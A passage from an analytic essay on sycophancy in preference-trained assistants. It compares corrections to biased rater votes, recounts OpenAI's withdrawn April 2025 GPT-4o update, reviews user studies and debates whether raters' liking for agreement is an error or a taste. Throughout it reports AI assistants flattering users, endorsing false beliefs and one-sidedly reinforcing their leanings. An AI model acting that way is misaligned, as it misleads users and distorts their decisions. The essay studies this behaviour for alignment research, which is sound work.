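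Nobody appears to have tested this. Anthropic's early ratings came from people rating replies in their own conversations, so Sharma and colleagues could not separate the two reasons by analyzing those ratings. In their misconception experiment, the raters had not written the prompts but still chose some persuasive falsehoods. The two studies used different prompts and answers, though, so comparing them would not settle the question.

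A direct test would be to show the same pairs to the person who wrote the prompt and to several other people, then train a reward model on each set of votes. Even if the conjecture is right, independent raters would help only with beliefs that most of them do not share, and they will often share common misconceptions.

### Four corrections applied to the same votes

No published experiment compares filtering, reweighting, a bias term and a penalty on the same mixed pairs. A made-up example can show what each would do in the ideal solution.

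Suppose raters value accuracy at 1 point and agreement with the user at 1.5. If the user is wrong, endorsing their belief leads by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 points and gets 62% of the votes. If the user is right, the endorsement is also accurate, so it leads by 2.5 points and gets 92%. Before training, the assistant gives the accurate answer 70% of the time, whatever the user believes. The developer then trains it at s = 1.

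| Correction | Endorses a user who is wrong | Endorses a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30% | 70% |
| Training with no correction | 41% | 97% |
| Subtract 0.5 from endorsements of false beliefs only | 30% | 97% |
| Subtract 0.5 from all endorsements | 30% | 95% |
| Subtract 1.5 from all endorsements | 14% | 86% |
| Subtract 2.6 from all endorsements | 5% | 68% |

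**Filtering** amounts to one of these subtractions. If a developer drops 39% of the votes for endorsements without checking who is right, the log-odds fall by 0.5 on every prompt. Dropping 78% lowers them by 1.5. To leave valid agreement alone, the developer has to drop only the votes for false endorsements, which requires knowing when the user is wrong. Filtering can also push the rate of false endorsement below where it started. If the developer drops every vote for a false endorsement, only votes for corrections remain, and the ideal solution never endorses a false belief.

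Filters that look for disagreement among raters miss a bias the raters share, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note. If most raters prefer agreement, these filters could even strengthen that bias, because they would treat votes for the majority's choice as reliable and be more likely to drop votes for answers that correct the user.

Blank and colleagues tested filtering on OLMo 3's preference data. They compared the activations behind each pair with the change that DPO made to the model, then dropped the pairs that matched it most closely. In earlier work, dropping 30,000 pairs this way removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but dropping up to 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs barely affected sycophancy. The researchers estimate that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs are enough to produce the full effect, so a developer would have to discard most of the data. Filtering might work better against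 mistaken votes by people, since this sycophancy came from the models that wrote the answers.

**Reweighting** follows the same arithmetic. The two answers tie if each vote for the false endorsement counts for 0.61 of a vote for the correction, and the correction wins at any lower weight. The judge model that sets the weights also has to detect that the user is wrong. If it only detects agreement, it will reduce the weight of valid agreement too. A judge as decisive as the one Horter and colleagues used could push the endorsement rate far below its starting level.

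**A bias term** for "agrees with the user" would subtract all of the raters' liking for agreement, which is 1.5 in the example. The developer can estimate that number by checking whether the user is right in a sample of factual prompts. The log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer are 0.5 when the user is wrong and 2.5 when the user is right. The value of agreement is half the sum, 1.5, and the value of accuracy is half the difference, 1. This works only if raters value accuracy and agreement equally in both situations. Ferrara and colleagues tested their bias term on names, length and formatting, but not on agreement.

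When the correction removes the full 1.5, the assistant gives the accurate answer 86% of the time whether or not the user is right. It endorses false beliefs less often than before training, because raters' preference for accuracy now has its full effect.

**The penalty** that Shapira and colleagues propose applies only when the user is wrong. For each prompt it is

λ = (1/s) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

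where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(s·r) among the reference policy's endorsements and corrections. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest one, by KL divergence, to the normally trained policy among all those that endorse the false belief no more often than the reference policy. If ordinary training already reduces endorsements, the penalty is zero.

The right penalty can depend on s. In the example with harmless and dangerous endorsements, it is 0.30 at s = 1 and 0.38 at s = 4. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of work, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds the average rate steady, though the rates on individual prompts can still change. Suppose two prompts both start with a rate of 30%, and endorsements score 1 point higher than other responses on the first prompt but the same as them on the second. At s = 1, a shared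 penalty of 0.55 keeps the average at 30%, but the rate rises to 40% on the first prompt and falls to 20% on the second.

A developer who knows that a user is wrong usually also knows the right answer and could reward it directly. The penalty is therefore most useful if a detector trained on factual questions can also detect false beliefs in conversations where nobody has checked the facts. Shapira and colleagues warn that such a detector would make mistakes and training might exploit them. They have not tested the penalty in training.

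The penalty stops at the reference policy's rate, which may already be high. On Yang and colleagues' advice test, OLMo 3 scored 83.9% before preference training and 87.9% after it. A penalty that worked perfectly would bring the score back to 83.9%. Tülu 3's score on the same test fell slightly during preference training, so its average penalty would be zero.

### The cost of disagreeing with users who are right

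A larger penalty can push sycophancy below its starting rate. In the example, subtracting 2.6 points reduces false endorsements to 5%. But if the developer cannot tell who is right and subtracts 2.6 points from every endorsement, the assistant confirms only 68% of true beliefs, fewer than before preference training. Fein and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in reward models, which accepted fewer valid suggestions after a direction for agreement was removed.

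Removing exactly the raters' bias can still reduce accuracy. In the example, if four in five users are right, the uncorrected assistant gives the accurate answer 89% of the time, compared with 86% after the full 1.5-point correction. A user's belief is evidence, so an assistant that ignores it loses information. How much an assistant should defer depends on how often users are right, which varies by topic.

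The kinds of mistakes an assistant makes matter as well as its accuracy. The uncorrected assistant makes most of its mistakes when the user is already wrong, and confirming a false belief leaves the user more confident in it. The corrected assistant sometimes disputes a true belief, which may at least prompt the user to check. A developer has to decide how to weigh these two errors and cannot do so from the raters' votes alone.

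### Penalties from inside the reward model

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell sycophantic answers from others using a reward model's activations. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. They chose the multiple so that, across answers to the same prompt, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward did.

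To test the corrected reward, Papadatos and Freedman asked a chat model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user really liked or disliked the poem. GPT-4 judged whether the added remark had made the feedback more positive. An assistant that ignores the user's taste would respond much the same way to both remarks. Papadatos and Freedman used each reward to choose the best of up to 32 answers. As the number of answers grew, the difference between the responses to the two remarks grew with the original reward and shrank with the corrected one.

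Shapira and colleagues cite this as evidence for a single penalty shared by all prompts. It shows that subtracting a detector's score can reduce sycophancy. But Papadatos and Freedman applied their penalty whether or not the user was right, and did not set it to preserve the starting rate. They selected among finished answers instead of training the assistant, and their test did not measure whether the feedback remained useful. They also warn that probes can be brittle. Training could be a harder test because the assistant would have many chances to find flattery that the probe misses.

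Two newer proposals try to reward good judgement instead of only penalising agreement. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) gives separate scores for resisting pressure, following the evidence in the prompt and keeping a consistent position, and adds a penalty for flattery and hedging. Its training examples include the same question with opposite evidence, so an assistant cannot score well just by never changing its answer. The developer has to supply the evidence, which is easier for a factual dispute than for advice about a marriage.

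*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) rewards an assistant using a scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum, which does not require anyone to know the right answer. The assistant answers the same question several times and each time predicts what the other answers will be. Answers that are more common than predicted score higher. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, an answer that reports the assistant's own view scores higher on average than one that repeats the user's, provided the other answers are honest and there are enough of them. However, the assistant's own view may be wrong, and the paper does not prove that training on this reward makes sycophancy less common.

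Yao and colleagues suggest a more specific goal than reducing agreement. An assistant should keep a firmly held answer when a user objects without giving a reason, trust a credible source more than a discredited one, and change loosely held answers more readily. None of the 13 models they tested did all three, but each ability appeared in at least one model. Qwen2.5 Instruct, for example, nearly always adopted the user's alternative when it held its own answer loosely, but only about a quarter of the time when it held its answer firmly. OLMo 2 gave up even its firmest answers every time.

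## Evidence from deployed assistants and their users

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that was so agreeable that the company withdrew it within days. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so sycophancy in a deployed assistant can reach a very large number of people. But OpenAI had changed several parts of the training at once, so the cause is hard to determine. Experiments with users involve far fewer people, but they can isolate an agreeable assistant's effects on users' judgement and on their ratings of the assistant.

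### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April. The company later acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

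OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer post of 2 May listed changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

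Two changes to a reward can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 1 point above an agreeable answer, while a new signal scores the agreeable answer 1.5 points higher. If the new signal makes up a quarter of the total, the correction still leads by 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1.5, or about 0.4 points. If the developer adds a second signal of the same kind and weight, the main reward falls to half the total and the agreeable answer leads by 0.25 points. Testing either signal alone would not have revealed this. These numbers are made up, because neither of OpenAI's posts gives the real weights.

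OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts had generally looked good, as had its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and the company's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, already discouraged it, but none of the release tests measured it.

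OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised more hands-on testing, an optional trial phase for users, and clearer announcements of small updates. In its first post, it had said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* suggested another cause, a change in the system prompt that the bloggers Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick had discussed. OpenAI did not list the system prompt among the causes, but said that changing the prompt on Sunday had reduced much of the harm. That doesn't show that the prompt was the cause, since a new instruction can suppress a behaviour that came from training. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argued that the update had worsened an existing problem of ChatGPT reinforcing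 some users' delusions, but its author did not know how often this happened.

Restoring the old model reversed all the changes together, so it did not show which one was the cause. To find out, OpenAI would have to train several versions of the model, each leaving out one of the changes, and compare them. The thumbs data may have been the main cause, a minor one, or harmless without the other changes. The A/B test is clearer evidence, because it shows that users approved of a model OpenAI would withdraw days later.

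### What agreement does to users' judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people talked with an assistant for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

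People who received the agreeable replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. When writing to the other person in the dispute, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other participants. Yet people rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and said they were more likely to use it again.

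In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling advice as AI-written would therefore probably not protect people from this influence.

The main weakness is the choice of comparison. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed the agreeable assistant in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other assistant to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being supported. The researchers left out a neutral assistant because people often took neutral replies as approval. The real conflicts were also ambiguous by design, so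 some people may have been right to think they had done nothing wrong.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

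### How much agreement users want

Users do not seem to want ever more agreement, however. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a default with no special instructions, one instructed to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, and two instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The researchers measured each version's accuracy on TruthfulQA while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

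| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with the accuracy-first version | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Users rated the accuracy-first version lowest, but they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the default. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 60% to 9% with no clear change in the ratings, so a developer watching only the ratings would have missed the drop. However, users were not discussing the TruthfulQA questions, and might have noticed obvious errors if they had been. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, so users may have objected to how it disagreed rather than to the disagreement itself.

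In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised two emails using one of the four versions. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so agreement does not always make the result worse.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a case where a sycophantic assistant may have helped. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, which had ordinary or more sycophantic instructions.

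The ordinary assistant was one-sided, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, it shrank the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth, whereas most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected such an assistant to push people further apart. People also became slightly more accurate on questions with correct answers. With the more sycophantic assistant, which raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, the gap was about the same as with no assistant.

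Users also rated the more sycophantic assistant slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be about as agreeable as users want. This would also fit the other studies. People would prefer an ordinary, fairly agreeable assistant to one that challenges them, but gain little from extra flattery.

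The effect on judgement seems to depend on what the assistant leaves out. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did. An assistant can praise someone's plan and still mention a fact that changes their mind. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were even. People who saw random examples of the rule found it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as people who worked with a default GPT model. Those using the GPT model nevertheless became more confident. An example chosen to fit someone's guess is unlikely to show them that the guess is too narrow.

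### When a better assistant gets a lower rating

Developers use users' ratings both to train an assistant and to decide whether a new version is an improvement. If users prefer agreement, both uses reward the assistant for agreeing with them even when they are wrong. If a developer corrects the training data and the assistant becomes more willing to tell people that they are wrong, its ratings may fall, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the correction failed. Collecting ratings from more users would not help, because a larger sample does not remove a preference that most of them share.

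Thumbs ratings are also harder to correct than ordinary comparisons. Ferrara and colleagues can estimate how raters' biases differ only if the raters judge some of the same pairs of answers, but users mostly rate replies in their own conversations. A developer cannot use those ratings as the trusted set for another correction either, because the assistant may be flattering the users who give them.

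Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI proposed, would help if users eventually discovered that the advice was bad, as they did in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. But if an assistant persuades someone not to apologise, that person may never find out that an apology would have saved the friendship. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also said they were more likely to return to the agreeable assistant, so a developer who measured satisfaction by repeat visits could end up rewarding agreement again.

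A more specific question might work better than a general rating. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants who rated chatbots for sycophancy easily told the highly sycophantic ones from the others (a difference of 2.3 standard deviations). Cheng and colleagues' participants, by contrast, often called the sycophantic assistant "objective" or "fair" in their written comments. People may notice flattery when asked about it, yet still reward it when asked whether an answer was good. A developer could collect both ratings, but would still have to decide how much to mark down a flattering answer.

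### What developers measure now

OpenAI has since trained directly against sycophancy by scoring answers in realistic conversations and using the score as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report released with the model in August 2025. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

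This is good evidence that the deployed assistant became less sycophantic by OpenAI's measure. It does not show how much of the improvement came from the new reward, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. The card's sycophancy section also does not report whether the model still accepted valid corrections. OpenAI did use user preferences between responses, among other signals such as measured correctness, to train the program that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a request.

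OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that ChatGPT adopted in August 2026, lists no separate test for sycophancy. It includes a test of whether a model encourages emotional reliance in long simulated conversations, but an assistant could pass this test and still confirm a user's false beliefs. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the company's policy in 96.1% of its replies on this test, compared with 98.9% for the previous model.

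The same card contains a correction for length. HealthBench, a test of health advice, awards points for items on a checklist, so a longer answer has more chances to score. OpenAI estimated the effect by running several models at different levels of wordiness, then deducted 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and added points at the same rate for shorter answers. This increased GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant from 1.2 points to 3.6, because Sol's answers were shorter. OpenAI could not have estimated the effect from ordinary scores alone, but some of the extra points that longer answers earned may have been for useful detail.

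Anthropic also tests for sycophancy before release. In June 2026, it reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which probably means answers that make the opposite mistake of being too discouraging. The company also measures how well its models follow its constitution, a written set of principles for their behaviour.

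Written principles let a developer mark an answer down even when users like it. OpenAI said in 2025 that when choosing rewards, it considered whether answers were correct, whether they followed its Model Spec, and whether users liked them. But someone still has to choose the principles and decide how much weight to give them relative to users' approval. If a judge model applies the principles, its own bias toward answers that agree with the user can affect the scores.

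Companies' own scores are hard to compare because each company chooses its own test. To compare models on one test, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As of September 2026, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend since 2024. Many of the messages concerned choices with no right answer, such as how much money to share, so the results measure how one-sided the models' advice is, but not how often they endorse a false belief.

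## Arguments over whether raters have an undistorted preference

When someone asks an assistant how much money to share with a stranger, no fact determines the right answer. A developer who wants to correct ratings of that advice must first decide what a correct rating would be. Horter and colleagues assume that raters have a true preference that bias distorts, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that choices alone cannot confirm this.

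Economists have a similar problem. They usually judge a policy by whether it gives people more of what they prefer, but experiments have shown that people's choices change with details that seem irrelevant. Economists disagree about whether a consistent preference underlies these choices.

### Setting aside choices made under misleading conditions

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid claims about what people want deep down. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may sway a choice but that a planner acting for the person would ignore. Examples are how someone presents the options and which one is the default. One option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If the person's choices conflict, the theory doesn't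 rank the options.

That would leave many conflicts open, so Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices in which the person misperceived the options. Their best example is American visitors to Britain who know that traffic comes from the right but look left, step into the road and get hit by a car. Nobody concludes that the visitors wanted to be run over, because they behave differently when they notice the traffic. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if the person made it under suspect conditions and chooses differently under sound ones. They treat the person as wrong about the options without questioning the person's aims.

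Suppose a rater working from memory picks an answer that endorses a user's false belief, but picks the correction after checking the facts. The theory at first ranks neither answer above the other. If the rater says they had thought the endorsement was accurate, the developer can discard the first choice and rank the correction higher, based on the rater's own second choice.

Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices because of the conditions under which they were made, whereas in Horter and colleagues' method a judge model lowers the weight of a vote according to the answer the rater chose. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would therefore also discard any votes that favoured the correction under those conditions. It discards more data, but the developer doesn't need to know in advance which answer is sound.

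Bernheim and Rangel doubt that a planner can resolve people's conflicting choices by asking them which should count. Suppose someone decides on Monday to skip dessert on Tuesday, then orders it when Tuesday comes. If the planner asks on Monday which decision to respect, the person answers a day ahead, just as they did when deciding to skip dessert, so the answer is hardly neutral. A rater's considered opinion may have the same weakness, since it is also a judgement made under particular conditions.

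### Is there a rational chooser inside?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject "preference purification", the philosopher Daniel Hausman's term for working out what someone would have chosen if their reasoning had not gone wrong. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe this chooser exists.

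One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug would typically sell it for $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. Receiving the mug first is a poor reason to value it twice as much. But this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues' main argument concerns Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They imagine a version of Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but the same feelings. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Those facts may still not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent. His choice would then depend on the display as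 much as before, even with all his errors removed.

Hausman replied that we can tell what Joe wants without imagining an inner chooser. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is good evidence that he prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues answered in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that Joe's regrets also depend on his situation. He regrets buying the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might have regretted having to eat the fruit if he had reached the counter without enough money for cake. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self doesn't help if his answer also depends on the situation he is in.

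Hausman's argument is convincing if Joe gives the same answer in both places, but much weaker if Joe is as Infante and colleagues describe him. Raters may resemble either version of Joe.

The two theories also overlap. Bernheim and Rangel would leave cake and fruit unranked as long as Joe has noticed both foods and knows what they are. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes, such as picking the more expensive tariff when several companies sell identical electricity. They see little harm in assuming that the customer wants to pay less for it.

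### Preferences that people form while answering

Some psychologists argue that people often have no settled preference until someone asks for one. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) argues that when people choose between complex or unfamiliar options, they often form their preferences as they choose.

His evidence includes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers compared two bets:

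- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the first asked a higher price for the second. Slovic explains that setting a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chances of winning. Sceptical economists repeated such experiments with higher stakes and tighter controls, and the reversals persisted. They disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that raters seldom face.

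The reversals matter for ratings because some developers ask raters to choose between two answers and others ask them to score each answer separately. When people choose, they may give extra weight to whatever seems most important. In another study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 4% of their figures implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. If raters behave similarly, the same raters could produce different assistants depending on whether they compare answers or score them.

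Questioning can also change later preferences. Wu cites a follow-up to the swapped-photograph experiment in which the manipulation affected people's later choices of faces. A rater who has to justify a choice may therefore come to prefer the option they just defended.

This research doesn't show that people never have preferences before someone asks. Slovic's claim is mainly about difficult choices, and the measured inconsistency among raters varies widely between questions.

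### A question with an answer and a question without one

The dispute matters little when a rating concerns a checkable fact. Suppose a user who needs 100 units of electricity a month is comparing two tariffs. The first costs $20 plus 20 cents a unit, and the second $5 plus 30 cents a unit. The user says the first is cheaper because its unit price is lower. One answer agrees, and the other points out that the first costs $40 and the second $35. Even if 60 of 100 raters prefer the answer that agrees, a developer can still train the assistant to give the correction. This requires assuming only that the user wants to pay less for the same electricity, not that the raters had a hidden preference for the correction.

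Suppose a parent asks how to tell a six-year-old that the family dog has died. Two answers give identical advice, but one begins with several sentences of sympathy. In a direct comparison, 70% of raters choose the sympathetic answer, but when they score each answer separately for usefulness, the shorter one does better. The developer could discard ratings from people who hadn't read both answers, as Bernheim and Rangel would allow. But if careful raters still give conflicting results, the developer can't use facts about dogs or children to determine which result is biased.

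The developer still needs a score for each answer. Infante and colleagues suggest a modest term for producing one, regularisation. An economist whose model gives every job seeker one home has to assign a home to people who have two or none. The assignment can be sensible without revealing where those people really live. Similarly, a developer can decide that sympathy should count for something without claiming to have discovered how much the raters really value it. Slovic quotes similar advice for designers of environmental surveys, which is to work as architects who build a defensible value rather than archaeologists who uncover one.

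Many answers raise both kinds of question. The arithmetic determines whether to make the correction about the tariffs, but not whether it should be friendly or curt.

### Who may overrule a rater

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that a developer's right to overrule raters, and the rule for correcting their votes, depend on why the developer asked them. Raters may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, like members of a small legislature.

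| Raters' role | What a vote contributes | When a developer may correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | A prediction of what the designers would choose | Whenever the designers disagree |
| Evidence about facts | A reason to believe that an answer is true or false | When stronger evidence points the other way |
| Evidence about a community's views | Information about what its members think | When the raters misrepresent the community |
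| Authority | Part of a decision about how the assistant should behave | Only under rules that leave the decision to the raters |

Suppose that 60% of raters want the assistant to be gentler with users who are wrong. If the designers hired the raters to imitate the designers' own judgement, they can reject this preference simply because they disagree with it. If they wanted to learn what the public thinks, they can adjust the figure if the raters are unusually young, but not because they dislike the result. If the raters have authority over how the assistant should behave, their shared preference is a decision, like an election result, and not a bias.

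Few raters have that kind of authority. Coyne argues that to have it, raters would need to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer would have to agree to be bound by their judgments. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they favoured applicants for rating work who agreed with them, which Coyne counts as extension. In its early project, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" for themselves, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence.

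A developer who is free to overrule raters also remains responsible for the result. Coyne warns against presenting an assistant as the product of independent human judgement while controlling those judgements. A company would be doing this if it reweighted votes until they matched its own view and then said it had recovered what people truly prefer.

Coyne recommends separate ratings for different kinds of question. Raters who judge whether a medicine's dosage is correct supply evidence about a fact. The designers may decide whether the assistant sounds excited or neutral, and a representative group should decide whether it takes a side in a political controversy. This would stop a developer from treating a political disagreement as noise, or a false dosage as a matter of taste. But someone still has to sort the questions into these kinds and decide how much each kind of rating counts when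 the ratings conflict. Coyne acknowledges the second problem and says that the designers, the evidence or a representative group could settle it too.

### The charge of paternalism

Horter and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by letting their judge model overrule raters only on errors that psychologists have long documented. This defence works well for the Linda problem, because logic determines the answer and correcting raters doesn't impose a taste on them. It works less well for other biases they mention, such as reacting more strongly to losses than to equal gains, or favouring immediate rewards. Experiments can show that these biases make people's choices inconsistent but, as with the mugs, may not show which choice is wrong. More years of experiments would not necessarily change that.

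The experiments also describe what people tend to do, while the judge model has to decide whether a bias affected one particular vote. On several biases, it performed close to chance. Bernheim and Rangel, who are more cautious, would replace a person's choices only when nearly all of them are suspect, as with severe dementia. They suggest replacing them with the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound.

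Infante and colleagues explain why the word "mistake" should be used carefully. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is acting for the child's good, but the child is not mistaken about liking chocolate. Calling the child's wish an error would make the parent's decision sound less paternalistic than it is. A developer who makes an assistant less comforting for users' own good is in a similar position. The decision may be a good one, but the developer should defend it as a decision about what is good for users.

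The charge of paternalism is weaker when correcting a rating benefits someone other than the rater. If a rater approves a dangerous dose of a medicine, overruling the rating protects a patient who had no say in it. A user who wants flattery and receives criticism can more reasonably object that the correction is paternalistic.

### Is a liking for agreement an error or a taste?

Horter and colleagues' defence doesn't directly cover sycophancy, because the errors they tested don't include a liking for agreement. Shapira and colleagues call this liking a labeller bias when it leads a reward model to reward agreement over correctness. That description fits factual questions but is harder to justify when a user wants reassurance.

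The best argument that it is an error is that people often don't know what they are choosing. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants described a sycophantic assistant as fair or objective. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, customers rated the misleading assistant much lower once they learned how their purchases had turned out. They had wanted a suitable product and believed the assistant was helping them find one. Even Bernheim and Rangel, who try not to second-guess people's aims, could discard the earlier ratings because the customers had misperceived what the assistant was offering.

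The argument for treating a preference for sycophancy as a taste rather than a bias is that people want more than information from a conversation. Someone who has written a poem for a funeral may know that it is clumsy and want encouragement to read it aloud. In the study described earlier, the people who chose to continue with a sycophantic assistant mostly valued feeling understood rather than the advice, so many of them seem to have known what they were choosing. A developer who insists that they should have wanted better advice is deciding for them that accuracy matters more than companionship.

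Each argument can be right about some of the votes, and when the question is factual, a developer can begin to tell which votes fit which argument. Suppose the 60 raters who preferred the wrong answer about the tariffs see the arithmetic and choose again. If 45 switch to the correction, their first votes were probably errors. The developer then offers the other 15 a new answer that gives the correct figures as warmly as the wrong answer did. If 12 choose it, they wanted the warmth and can have it in a correct answer. The last three may distrust the arithmetic, or they may prefer an assistant that tells people they are right. The developer can ignore those three votes if it is using raters as evidence about the tariffs, but would have to count them if the raters had authority over how the assistant behaves.

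The same procedure is less informative when someone asks whether to apologise to a friend. Raters who read a good argument for apologising may change their votes, some because they noticed a consideration they had missed. Others, like Joe in front of the mirror, may be giving more weight to whatever they have just been shown, and an equally good argument for not apologising might have moved them the other way.
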